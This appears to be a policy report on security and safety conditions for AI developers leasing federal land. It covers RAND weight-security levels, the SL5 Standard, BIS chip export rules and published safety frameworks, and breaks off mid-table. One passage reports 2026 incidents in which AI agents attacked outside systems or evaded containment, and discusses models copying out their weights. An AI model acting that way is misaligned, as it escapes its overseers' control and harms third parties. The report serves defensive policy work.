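To check copies of the weights, an assessor needs access to the whole company. RAND recommends keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed places and having several people, including a senior executive, approve every full copy. The assessor can list the copies, report any that lack an approval, and check that each approver is on the short list of people allowed to approve copies. Unlisted copies are harder to find, because a compressed or split file no longer looks like the original. The assessor can also read the access logs, which from SL2 upwards the company must keep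 in a system that allows new entries but no edits.

The same assessor can check records for things a building inspection would not reveal. Personnel files show whether staff with access to the weights were screened every six months, as SL3 requires, and the payroll shows the size of the security team. At SL4, company records should also show that somebody vetted the investors. These records contain personal and commercial information, so a developer will probably resist letting officials read them and prefer an outside firm that reports only its conclusions.

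Some security measures can be checked only by attacking them. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight when a user asks for it by number. The code looks harmless, but anyone who runs it enough times can copy the whole model. A company's documents won't show whether its vetted software has a flaw like this, or whether its alarms go off when someone tries to exploit one.

The independent layers of defence are also hard to judge on paper. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of beating any one layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of beating two is 9%, four is 0.8% and eight is less than 0.01%. But if all eight depend on the same login system, an attacker who breaks it may pass them all, which would put the chance back at 30%. RAND proposes that testers attack each layer separately, assuming all the others have failed, and count the failure of any one layer as a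 failure of the whole system.

How much a security test can show depends on who runs it. SL2 already requires an accredited outside firm to test the system, so an agency can ask for that report. For SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team with substantial funding, the system's design and code, and employee credentials so that it can simulate an insider attack. For SL4, the team should also have a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's framework, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that commercial testers can't reproduce the techniques of state attackers. He proposes quarterly exercises led by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA, with physical break-ins and software flaws unknown to the vendor. A developer that holds an agency lease might accept this more readily than one that doesn't. But few companies would want intelligence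 agencies to practise stealing their main asset, and an agency would have to say who sees the results.

### What existing certificates show

Developers already hold security certificates, and it would be convenient if an agency could accept them. Four come up most often.

| Certificate | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | What it can leave out about weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedRAMP High | A cloud service offered to federal agencies, against controls for high-impact systems | An accredited independent assessor; the government then authorises the service | Training clusters, research machines and any copy outside the service's boundary |
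| CMMC | A defence contractor's systems that handle sensitive government information | The contractor itself, an accredited assessor or the Defense Department, depending on the level | Weights that the department doesn't treat as its own sensitive information |
| SOC 2 | Controls that a company describes for a particular service, against criteria from the accounting profession | An accounting firm that the company hires | Anything outside the company's description of the service |
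| ISO 27001 | The company's system for managing security risks | A certification body, with yearly visits during a three-year certificate | Units outside the chosen scope, and the strength of particular defences |

The Defense Department introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), an outside check, after relying on contractors' own word about their security. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds 24 more to defend against skilled and persistent attackers.

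None of the four mentions model weights. A developer could hold all of them and still let any researcher copy the weights to another machine, if its research systems fell outside the certified boundary. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 leave the company the most freedom, because it largely chooses its own controls and neither specifies what sort of attacker they should stop. Both are reasonable evidence that a company takes routine security seriously, and so perhaps that it meets SL1 and part of SL2.

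FedRAMP High and CMMC are stricter, and RAND uses measures from both without requiring the certificates. Its SL3 benchmark includes the measures in CMMC Level 3, which the Defense Department was still writing in 2024, and its SL4 benchmark includes the FedRAMP High controls. Those controls are only one of about 40 measures that SL4 adds to SL3. Biden's order, which drew on FedRAMP High for computing hardware, would therefore have covered a small part of what RAND thinks necessary against state attackers.

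Before accepting a certificate, an agency can check whether the assessment covered the systems that store the weights or can reach them. The assessor's report should show this. If the assessment left them out, the agency can ask the developer to have the same assessor test its training cluster against the same controls. A private cluster could not obtain a FedRAMP authorisation, but the assessor's findings would be just as useful without one.

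### What developers claim

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, lists twelve developers that have published policies on severe risks from their models. METR found that information security is a common element of these policies. Their security provisions are mostly promises about what the company will do once a model becomes dangerous enough.

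Some of these promises are modest. In 2025, Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind planned SL2 protection for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. By RAND's definitions, SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Nevo also found that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

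In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put stronger safeguards in place for a new model, Claude Opus 4. They covered criminal groups and most employees, but not states that target the company specifically or insiders with unusually deep access. That falls somewhat short of SL3, which covers employees who have access to the weights. xAI wrote the same year that its security was good enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing, which comes close to claiming SL3. Both were the companies' own statements, and neither came with an assessor's finding against RAND's benchmarks.

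The outside estimates cover the industry as a whole and concern the highest level, SL5. Nevo judges that no existing facility or security plan lets a developer make full use of a frontier system while defending it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, likewise considers that current best practice falls short of SL5 and will probably still do so when AI systems can automate AI research. Both have an interest in this conclusion, since Nevo is proposing a national programme to reach SL5 and the institute hosts a group that works towards it. But RAND's measures for SL5 include equipment that nobody has built, so both are very likely right. It is much less clear where particular companies stand between SL2 and SL4, and an agency would have to find that out for itself.

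### The SL5 Standard

The institute's group, the SL5 Task Force, has begun to turn the top level into something closer to a specification. Version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is labelled a preliminary draft. More than 100 security specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies contributed to the project. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose knowledge is years ahead of public research, working for years with up to $1 billion.

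The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, from which federal agencies generally pick controls for their own systems, as MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* explains. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds guidance or fills in blanks for a particular use. For instance, under one control in the catalogue, an organisation must require two people to authorise certain actions, but it can choose which actions. Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to focus on actions that involve the weights or the keys that protect them. Because the controls already have numbers and established assessment methods, an outside assessor could use the overlay more easily than RAND's lists.

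So far the overlay covers only the parts that take years to prepare:

- Buildings. Weights and anything with a network path to them must sit in rooms that follow the government's rules for top secret intelligence facilities. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with shielding against radio signals and double-door entrances that stop anyone slipping in behind an employee.
- Chips. Processors should keep the model secret even from the computer that hosts them, and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's processor for part of this protection, and makers of commercial chips don't generally promise to resist physical attack. New security features take years to design, so developers must press the makers now.
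- People. A company needs its own vetting system, with five grades that stand in for security clearances. Only staff in the highest grade may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and always in pairs.
- Suppliers. Developers must inspect components for tampering and counterfeits, and pass the same duties on to their suppliers' subcontractors.

This timing matters to an agency that leases land because shielding and extra doors cost a developer much less to include in a building plan than to add to a data centre full of running machines. The agency could ask for a building that the tenant can later upgrade to SL5. Nevo suggests that the Defense or Energy Department start with small pilot sites that only run finished models, then build full-scale facilities at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

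The draft isn't ready to be used as a lease term. The team says it doesn't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a determined state. If such links can't be secured, developers would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model across several data centres. Each company sets any values the overlay leaves blank, and its chief security officer or the site manager decides whether a facility meets the building rules. For government intelligence facilities, an official makes that decision, and an agency that adopted the draft would need to take it over from the company.

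The SL5 team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme that offers placements with the team. NIST is also writing AI overlays of its own, but for a different purpose. They are voluntary, and NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's moderate controls in place. The SL5 team intends to build on the Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information. An agency that wrote "NIST's AI overlays" into a lease would therefore get the weaker set of controls.

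### The limits of protecting weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which leaves nothing to steal, so RAND excludes published models from its framework. Security matters more for developers that withhold their best models, and its benefit depends on how far those models are ahead of public ones. If public models catch up within six months, good protection keeps the capability from thieves for about six months. That delay may matter a lot for a model that can find software flaws on its own, but little for one that writes better marketing copy.

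A condition could reasonably run from the start of training until the developer publishes the weights. Leaks do happen before publication. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. An intruder could also alter the weights before publication, planting a hidden behaviour in every copy that people download. RAND's levels concern theft, while Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect the weights from tampering. Ending the condition at publication could, however, let a developer escape expensive security requirements by publishing a model that it would have been wiser to keep private.

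A more troublesome objection is that a rival may not need the weights at all. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND studied how developers could protect the techniques and know-how behind their models. They held a workshop with 20 experts and identified 44 ways for such knowledge to escape. Insights are harder to protect than weights, which are a huge file that a company can lock away, because an insight may fit into a few sentences and is found in code, slides, chat messages and the heads of everyone who works with it. Workshop participants thought that an insight as important as the one behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

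The know-how is very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years of a developer's unpublished progress would need only an eighth as much computing to match its results. But a thief would need chips, data and good engineers to make much direct use of it, whereas anyone who steals the weights can use them at once. Protecting weights therefore still does most to stop criminals and small groups, but it leaves the biggest gap against states and large companies that can train models themselves.

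Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, which supplement the levels for weights. The lower two are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, separate networks and a programme to detect insiders, which all leave records an assessor can read. At the fourth and fifth levels, a company would have to divide its staff into compartments and restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to. An agency could check that such rules exist, but it would rarely learn whether people followed them, because conversations leave no log. It would also be asking for large changes in how researchers work in exchange for land or power, although the team takes no position on whether society is better off if most such insights stay secret.

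RAND built its security levels around people who want to steal a model, but in several of the serious incidents of 2026, developers' own AI agents attacked outside systems or got round the controls meant to contain them. Some weight security measures would also help against such agents. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and they expect the defences against states to cover much of that risk. They would confine the experiments that AI systems run to environments with few privileges, away from the machines that hold the weights. RAND's SL4 benchmark has software inside the secure set-up constantly trying to reach the internet, which would reveal a hole before a misbehaving agent used it. But the first version of the SL5 Standard contains no measures specifically for misaligned models.

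An AI agent can do damage without copying its weights. A limit of 50 gigabytes of outgoing data a year would stop it from copying a one-terabyte model, but an attack on another company's server may need only a few kilobytes. An agent with permission to use the internet could send those while every guard, log and access list worked as intended. Cutting the connection would stop most such attacks, but developers can't do that for agents whose job is to work online. For those agents, a government agency would learn more from tests of the developer's containment, and from prompt reports when it fails, than from any security level.

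## Security conditions in chip export licences

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written more detailed security conditions for chip exports than other agencies have for land or power. Between October 2024 and November 2026 it issued four rules that tied the supply of chips to how well the recipient protects them, who may use them or, occasionally, what happens to the models trained on them. BIS has since withdrawn two of these rules, but they are still worth studying because BIS had to work out how an official could tell whether an overseas company was keeping its promises.

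| Rule | Main duties | Evidence | Who checks, and how often | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre validated end-user programme (October 2024, withdrawn November 2026) | Guard the chips, keep barred users out, limit computing power for countries of concern | Security plans, then lists of chips, customers and uses | BIS receives reports every six months; officials visit when they think it necessary | Change, suspension or loss of approved status |
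| AI diffusion rule (January 2025, withdrawn November 2026) | Meet the federal cloud baseline, account for every chip, train and store the most advanced models only in permitted places | An assessor's attestation, chip counts for each site, five years of records | An accredited assessor every year; BIS receives chip counts every six months and can audit | Loss of status in one country or worldwide, refusal of chips or licences |
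| China and Macau rule (January 2026) | Screen remote users, describe physical security, control weights trained on rented chips | The exporter's certifications, a laboratory's test result | A US laboratory samples every shipment; BIS checks certifications "routinely" | A presumption that BIS will refuse the licence |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Get a licence before supplying data centres that rent a lot of computing to Chinese and certain other companies | Records of how the data centre vets its customers | The exporter, before the sale; monthly reports on some shipments | Restrictions on future exports |

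### Approving a data centre in advance

A validated end user is a recipient that the government has vetted, so exporters can ship to it without applying for a licence each time. BIS already ran such a scheme for companies in China and India. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) added a version for data centres in other countries. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, were not eligible for the new version.

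Applicants had to list their current and potential customers, unless a law or another exceptional circumstance prevented it, and describe how they guarded each location and controlled employees' access. Their security plans had to cover logging, staff vetting, incident response and the computing power that each use required. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments assessed the application, and the host country's government had to give the US government assurances about safe and secure use.

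BIS set the conditions for each approved operator in a letter. Its examples of conditions included barring anyone who works for an organisation on the US trade blacklist, admitting American inspectors, and denying countries of concern computing power above a set threshold. It set no minimum security standard for all operators. In its explanation of the rule, BIS mentioned compliance with relevant NIST standards as part of the cybersecurity plan, but the regulation itself required only a plan.

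BIS treated everything in an application as "continuing representations" of the facts, and the operator had to report any material change promptly. An operator that had described round-the-clock monitoring and then dropped the night shift would have had to tell BIS, even if its letter did not mention monitoring. This requirement avoids a weakness of Biden's land order, under which a bidder's security plan bound the company only if the agency copied it into the lease.

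Every January and July, operators reported which chips they held, when the chips had arrived and who had received them, how they were using the computing power, and what each customer did with its share. Exporters had to tell the operator in writing what they were shipping, and both had to keep the notices, so officials could compare two sets of records. Officials could also visit, but the rule did not set a frequency, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised only to review records "on a periodic basis".

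### The diffusion rule's security terms

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS published the diffusion rule, a much broader rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. Its security terms, 19 numbered paragraphs in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations, set the common standard that the 2024 programme had lacked.

Data centres had to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the federal cloud baseline, as well as nine further controls from NIST's catalogue. Every year, a FedRAMP-accredited assessor that had already taken a cloud provider through FedRAMP High had to attest that they did. BIS did not require FedRAMP authorisation itself, so private training clusters could qualify.

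An inspector with no technical training could have checked some of the terms. The server core was not allowed to have windows, and the operator needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to plan for someone seizing the chips, and to report within 30 days any chips lost or stolen in transit.

The terms on model weights needed more expertise. For the most advanced models, the operator had to review every interface that gave access to the weights, decide how much output each one needed for its legitimate purpose, and cap its output rate at that level. If the cap would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface that it had secured against extraction.

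For a one-terabyte model, the BIS rule's six-month threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second for each interface, the rate at which sending the whole file would take six months. RAND's SL4 limit on outgoing data is 40 times stricter and covers all connections together. If a thief needs only a tenth of the file, as RAND advises developers to assume, an interface running just under the BIS threshold could leak that much in about 18 days. But an assessor could have applied the BIS rule fairly easily, since the operator had to set a rate for each interface and monitor it.

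The security conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule were never enforced. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to comply with the paragraphs on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting, which were probably the most expensive. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. At about the same time, it issued guidance on preventing chip diversion, which Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes, but the guidance is advisory, so inspectors cannot enforce it.

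The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026, along with the validated end-user programme for data centres and the export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS never required an operator to produce the yearly attestation, so there is no evidence of what it would have cost or how many gaps assessors would have found.

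### China and the Gulf

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets the agency consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau case by case if the exporter makes a set of certifications. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse these exports. Several of the certifications concern trade, including one that the computing power the exporter ships to China and Macau is at most half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product.

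The strictest check takes place before the chips leave the United States. A laboratory picks a sample from each shipment and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in any party to the deal. BIS can withdraw the laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. The test works well for checking performance, but it does not cover how the buyer protects or uses the chips.

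The checks on the buyer are much weaker. According to BIS's summary of the rule, the recipient must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", but the clause headed "Security demonstration" only requires the exporter to describe the buyer's physical security. It sets no standard and requires no assessor to confirm the description. The exporter must also pass on a description of how the buyer screens its customers and list any remote users in China, Macau and six other countries, or with parent companies there. BIS plans to confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. American officials would need Beijing's consent to visit a data centre in China.

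The conditions on chip exports to the Gulf are harder to assess because the terms are mainly in individual licences and approvals, which export law generally keeps confidential. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, and said both would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements. Under the November 2026 rule, shipments to the Emirates need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain pre-approved entities, according to Holland & Knight.

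### Few conditions concern the models

Nearly all these terms protect chips or exclude certain users. The 2024 programme included no example of a condition on how developers handle their models. Its reports would have shown BIS how customers used the computing power, but it did not require customers to test their models or secure the weights.

In the diffusion rule, four of the 19 paragraphs set specific duties for models, two of them only in sub-clauses:

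- Paragraph 7 restricted where approved companies could train the most advanced models. They could fine-tune an existing model elsewhere if this took no more than 25% of the computing operations used in its original training.
- Paragraph 8 restricted where they could store or send the weights.
- Paragraph 14 classed weights and proprietary training techniques as high-impact information, which brought them under the strictest federal controls.
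- Paragraph 15 contained the limits on output, and required the operator to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used.

Paragraph 15 also called for logs of how people used AI services. None of the terms applied to weights that a developer intentionally published.

One of the China rule's nine headings contains its two terms on AI models. The first bars the transfer of weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The second bars military and other prohibited users from remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. Both apply only where the buyer or end user rents out computing power, so they don't cover a Chinese developer that buys chips only for its own use. They are also hard to check, because the exporter may verify compliance by asking the buyer.

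All of these model terms concern who can obtain a model or where it is kept. None requires a developer to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities, follow a safety framework or report that a model has escaped its controls. Export officials worry mainly about foreign adversaries, so chip rules help an agency much less with safety than with security.

The terms also bind the holder of the approval, which may not be the developer. A data centre operator could apply for the diffusion rule's national status only if it owned its computing capacity, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, BIS's notice on the new approvals. A developer that rented chips from such an operator would have faced the conditions only through its rental contract.

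### Counting chips and locating them

An operator's inventory is the simplest evidence of where chips are. An official adds up what exporters shipped, subtracts the chips that have failed or moved, and compares the result with the operator's list. The diffusion rule required reporting of the figures needed for this calculation, including chips lost, damaged, relocated or resold. The comparison catches careless errors and crude theft, but an operator can report stolen chips as broken unless it also has to show the broken ones.

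Inspectors can visit a site to check that the chips an operator has reported are there. Suppose an operator reports 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 500. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has sold only 100, the chance falls to 45%, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance. The inspector has to choose the serial numbers, and should read each chip's identity electronically because labels are easy to swap. A visit covers only one day, so an operator with two sites could move chips between them. Officials can prevent this by inspecting both sites at once.

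Timing signals could check location between visits. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within five milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. This rules out China, because its nearest territory, on Hainan island, is well over twice as far. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the key.

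The method can't show which building a chip is in. In this example the chip might be in Singapore, in Malaysia or on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, so officials would need more servers to narrow down its location. A chip on an isolated network can't respond to the servers, and security rules may require that isolation. None of the 2024, 2025 and January 2026 rules required such signals.

### Finding out who uses the chips

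A company in China can use a chip over the internet even if the chip stays in its approved location. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is meant to close this gap (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

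The obvious way to get round a threshold is to split the order. A Chinese company that wants 2,000 chips could rent 500 through each of four resellers. The rule counts indirect access through intermediaries and adds up capacity across linked data centres, which Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says include digitally connected sites. But someone still has to discover that the same company is renting through all four resellers.

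BIS requires chip exporters to obtain and keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a stronger rule, under which the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Either way, a data centre gains nothing by withholding information, whereas silence would be its best defence under a rule that punished only proven violations.

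A foreign data centre also needs a licence if it later starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company above the threshold. According to the National Law Review, exporters must warn recipients of this when they ship without a licence. Operators that were already providing such access have 90 days to obtain a licence. But the exporter sees only the customer records that the operator chooses to show, and a forged ownership record could deceive both the exporter and the operator.

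Electricity use gives officials some independent evidence of whether a site is running the chips it declares. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity consumption, The Vanguard USA reports. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full load need about seven megawatts before cooling. If a site claims to run that many but draws two megawatts, some chips are idle or missing, or the inventory is false. Neither meter readings nor on-site inspections show whether the chips serve a military customer or a shopping website. Officials need usage logs and contracts for that, and even these show what a customer said it was doing more reliably than what it did.

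### What BIS has enforced

The diffusion rule shows that detailed licence conditions achieve little without enforcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the order to stop enforcing the rule. It found that the rule remained legally in effect, but that its licensing, reporting and compliance duties no longer worked in practice. It also concluded that the Commerce Department's press release was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

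The GAO settled a legal question and did not examine how well BIS inspects. The four rules, from 2024, 2025 and January 2026, give little idea of how much inspection to expect. They do not set a number of visits, assign staff to the new work or commit BIS to publishing what its officials find. BIS estimated that the data-centre programme would lead to about ten licence applications and the China rule to 100 more a year, and that each form would take roughly half an hour. That half-hour plainly leaves out the work of judging a data centre's security and the time officials would need to check the answers. If BIS approved 100 licences a year, each for a single site, and visited every site once, its officials would make about two visits a week, many of them in China.

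There is good reason to think that chips are diverted. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said that members of the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion there.

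Recipients with American headquarters are exempt from that requirement if someone reports on the shipments. Katten's lawyers think the recipients must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must report. Either way, BIS can catch deliberate false reports only by comparing the figures with evidence the reporting company does not control.

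The November rule also allows for pressure on governments. The Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond by restricting imports or blacklisting organisations, according to The Vanguard USA. This might persuade a host government to grant access to sites that American inspectors can't enter on their own. It is too early to say whether officials will carry out the threat.

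### What a land-leasing agency could copy

The Army or the Energy Department could take several of these clauses almost word for word, because a contract is enough to make them binding:

- Everything in the bidder's security plan remains a statement of fact for the length of the lease, and the tenant must report any material change.
- An assessor with relevant experience and no financial stake in the tenant attests to security every year and sends the result to the agency, which can reject an assessor it no longer trusts.
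- The tenant reports its chips and customers every six months, and accounts for chips that have failed or left the site.
- The tenant must tell the agency when it falls short, and a refusal to provide information counts as a breach.

The agency could check the answers more easily than BIS, because the site is in the United States, the agency's own staff may control the gate, and a utility can supply the meter readings. The agency could also adopt the diffusion rule's terms on model weights, after tightening the six-month line, but the lease would need careful wording to cover copies that the tenant keeps elsewhere.

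The reach of export controls is much harder to copy in a lease. A licence requirement can still apply when a chip passes to a new owner in another country, whereas a lease binds the company that signed it. The Commerce Department has exclusive responsibility for investigating violations of export law, so a landlord could not fine a tenant under that law or deny the tenant foreign chip sales. The landlord would have to rely on its own remedies, such as contractual charges or ending the lease. The BIS conditions would not apply to most frontier developers training in the United States, because a chip bought and installed there needs no export licence.

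Export conditions can also end for reasons unrelated to security. Under the 2024 programme, a condition on particular chips ended once those chips no longer needed a licence for that destination, which could easily happen as newer chips overtook them. An agency that leases land can write a duty into the lease that lasts as long as the tenant occupies the site, whichever chips the tenant uses. The Commerce Department set aside the diffusion rule for every company with one press release, but an agency with separate leases would have to decide, tenant by tenant, not to enforce them.

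## Published safety frameworks and whether developers follow them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Neither the chip rules nor Biden's land order required developers to follow their frameworks. Such a condition would be easy to write because the developer has already drafted the rules, and a company can hardly object when an agency asks it to keep a public promise. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have had a similar idea, and California can already fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

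### What a framework contains

Most frameworks set capability thresholds, describe the evaluations that show whether a model has reached them, list safeguards, and specify who makes decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a fairly detailed example, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

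OpenAI tests models during development and before release against a High and a Critical threshold for each kind of capability. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

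OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards before a model rated High is released, and stronger protection for its weights during development. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it published the framework, which commits it to "halt further development" until it has.

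OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision and can reverse it.

### Existence, content and adherence

An agency could use frameworks for three different conditions, which need very different evidence.

| Condition | Evidence | Who can check it | What it can miss |
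| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer has a framework | A published document | Any official, in minutes | A document that promises almost nothing |
| The framework has set elements | The text, compared with a rubric | Trained staff, in a few days | Badly chosen thresholds, and promises that nobody keeps |
| The developer adheres to it | Test results, internal reports, records of decisions, training logs | Someone with access to the company | Poor tests, and decisions that nobody wrote down |

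Requiring developers to have a published safety framework would exclude almost nobody likely to bid for American federal land, because the leading American developers all have one. It would exclude some other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no full published framework, although Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had promised one at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

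Checking a framework's content takes longer, mainly because small differences in wording determine whether a developer has made a promise. For example, a promise to stop training at a threshold is no longer a promise if "will" is changed to "may consider". An official can mark each required element as present or absent and quote the sentence that supports the mark, so that the company can dispute the mark.

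Outsiders can sometimes see that a developer has broken a promise to publish something. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, although the company's framework committed it to share evaluation results. Promises about testing, safeguards and internal decisions are more important, but outsiders mostly cannot see whether developers keep them.

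At least some companies have evidence of whether they follow their frameworks. OpenAI's framework calls for a Capabilities Report with test results and a Safeguards Report on planned protections, both for its Safety Advisory Group. An agency could ask for these reports, the dates of the decisions that followed, and a list of training runs and releases. An official with no technical training could then spot a released model that has no report. Judging whether the tests were any good takes specialists, and the company's staff may know about problems that no report mentions.

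### What the laws require

California's *SB 53*, enacted in September 2025, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, implement and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches subjects including thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Developers must review their frameworks every year. They can change them at any time, but must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days.

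The law therefore requires developers to have a framework, cover certain subjects in it and follow it. They must describe how they handle each subject, but they can choose an undemanding approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. For example, a prosecutor could not enforce a statement that the company "may" consult outside experts.

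New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A new office in New York's financial services department will administer the Act. The office can write regulations (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*), so it could in principle define terms that California has left vague.

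The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and the first commitment in its safety chapter is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. They give the framework to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. Since August 2026, the office has been able to demand information and access to models.

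The European code also goes further on adherence than the American laws. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for companies to keep a log of how and why they updated their framework. At least once a year, companies must also assess whether they have followed the framework, list any lapses with the reasons, and give the assessment to the AI Office. An American agency could ask a tenant for a copy, which would take the tenant almost no extra work. But the assessment is still the company's account of itself, and a company that has not signed the code may not have written one.

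### What the scorecards measure

Three recent studies have scored AI developers' safety frameworks, commitments or practices. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the text of twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration, starting in 2023. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade companies on a wider range of safety practices.

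| Study | What it scored | Rubric | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100% | Framework texts only | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), median 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies | 30 yes-or-no indicators | What companies had published by the end of 2024 | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI), mean 53% |
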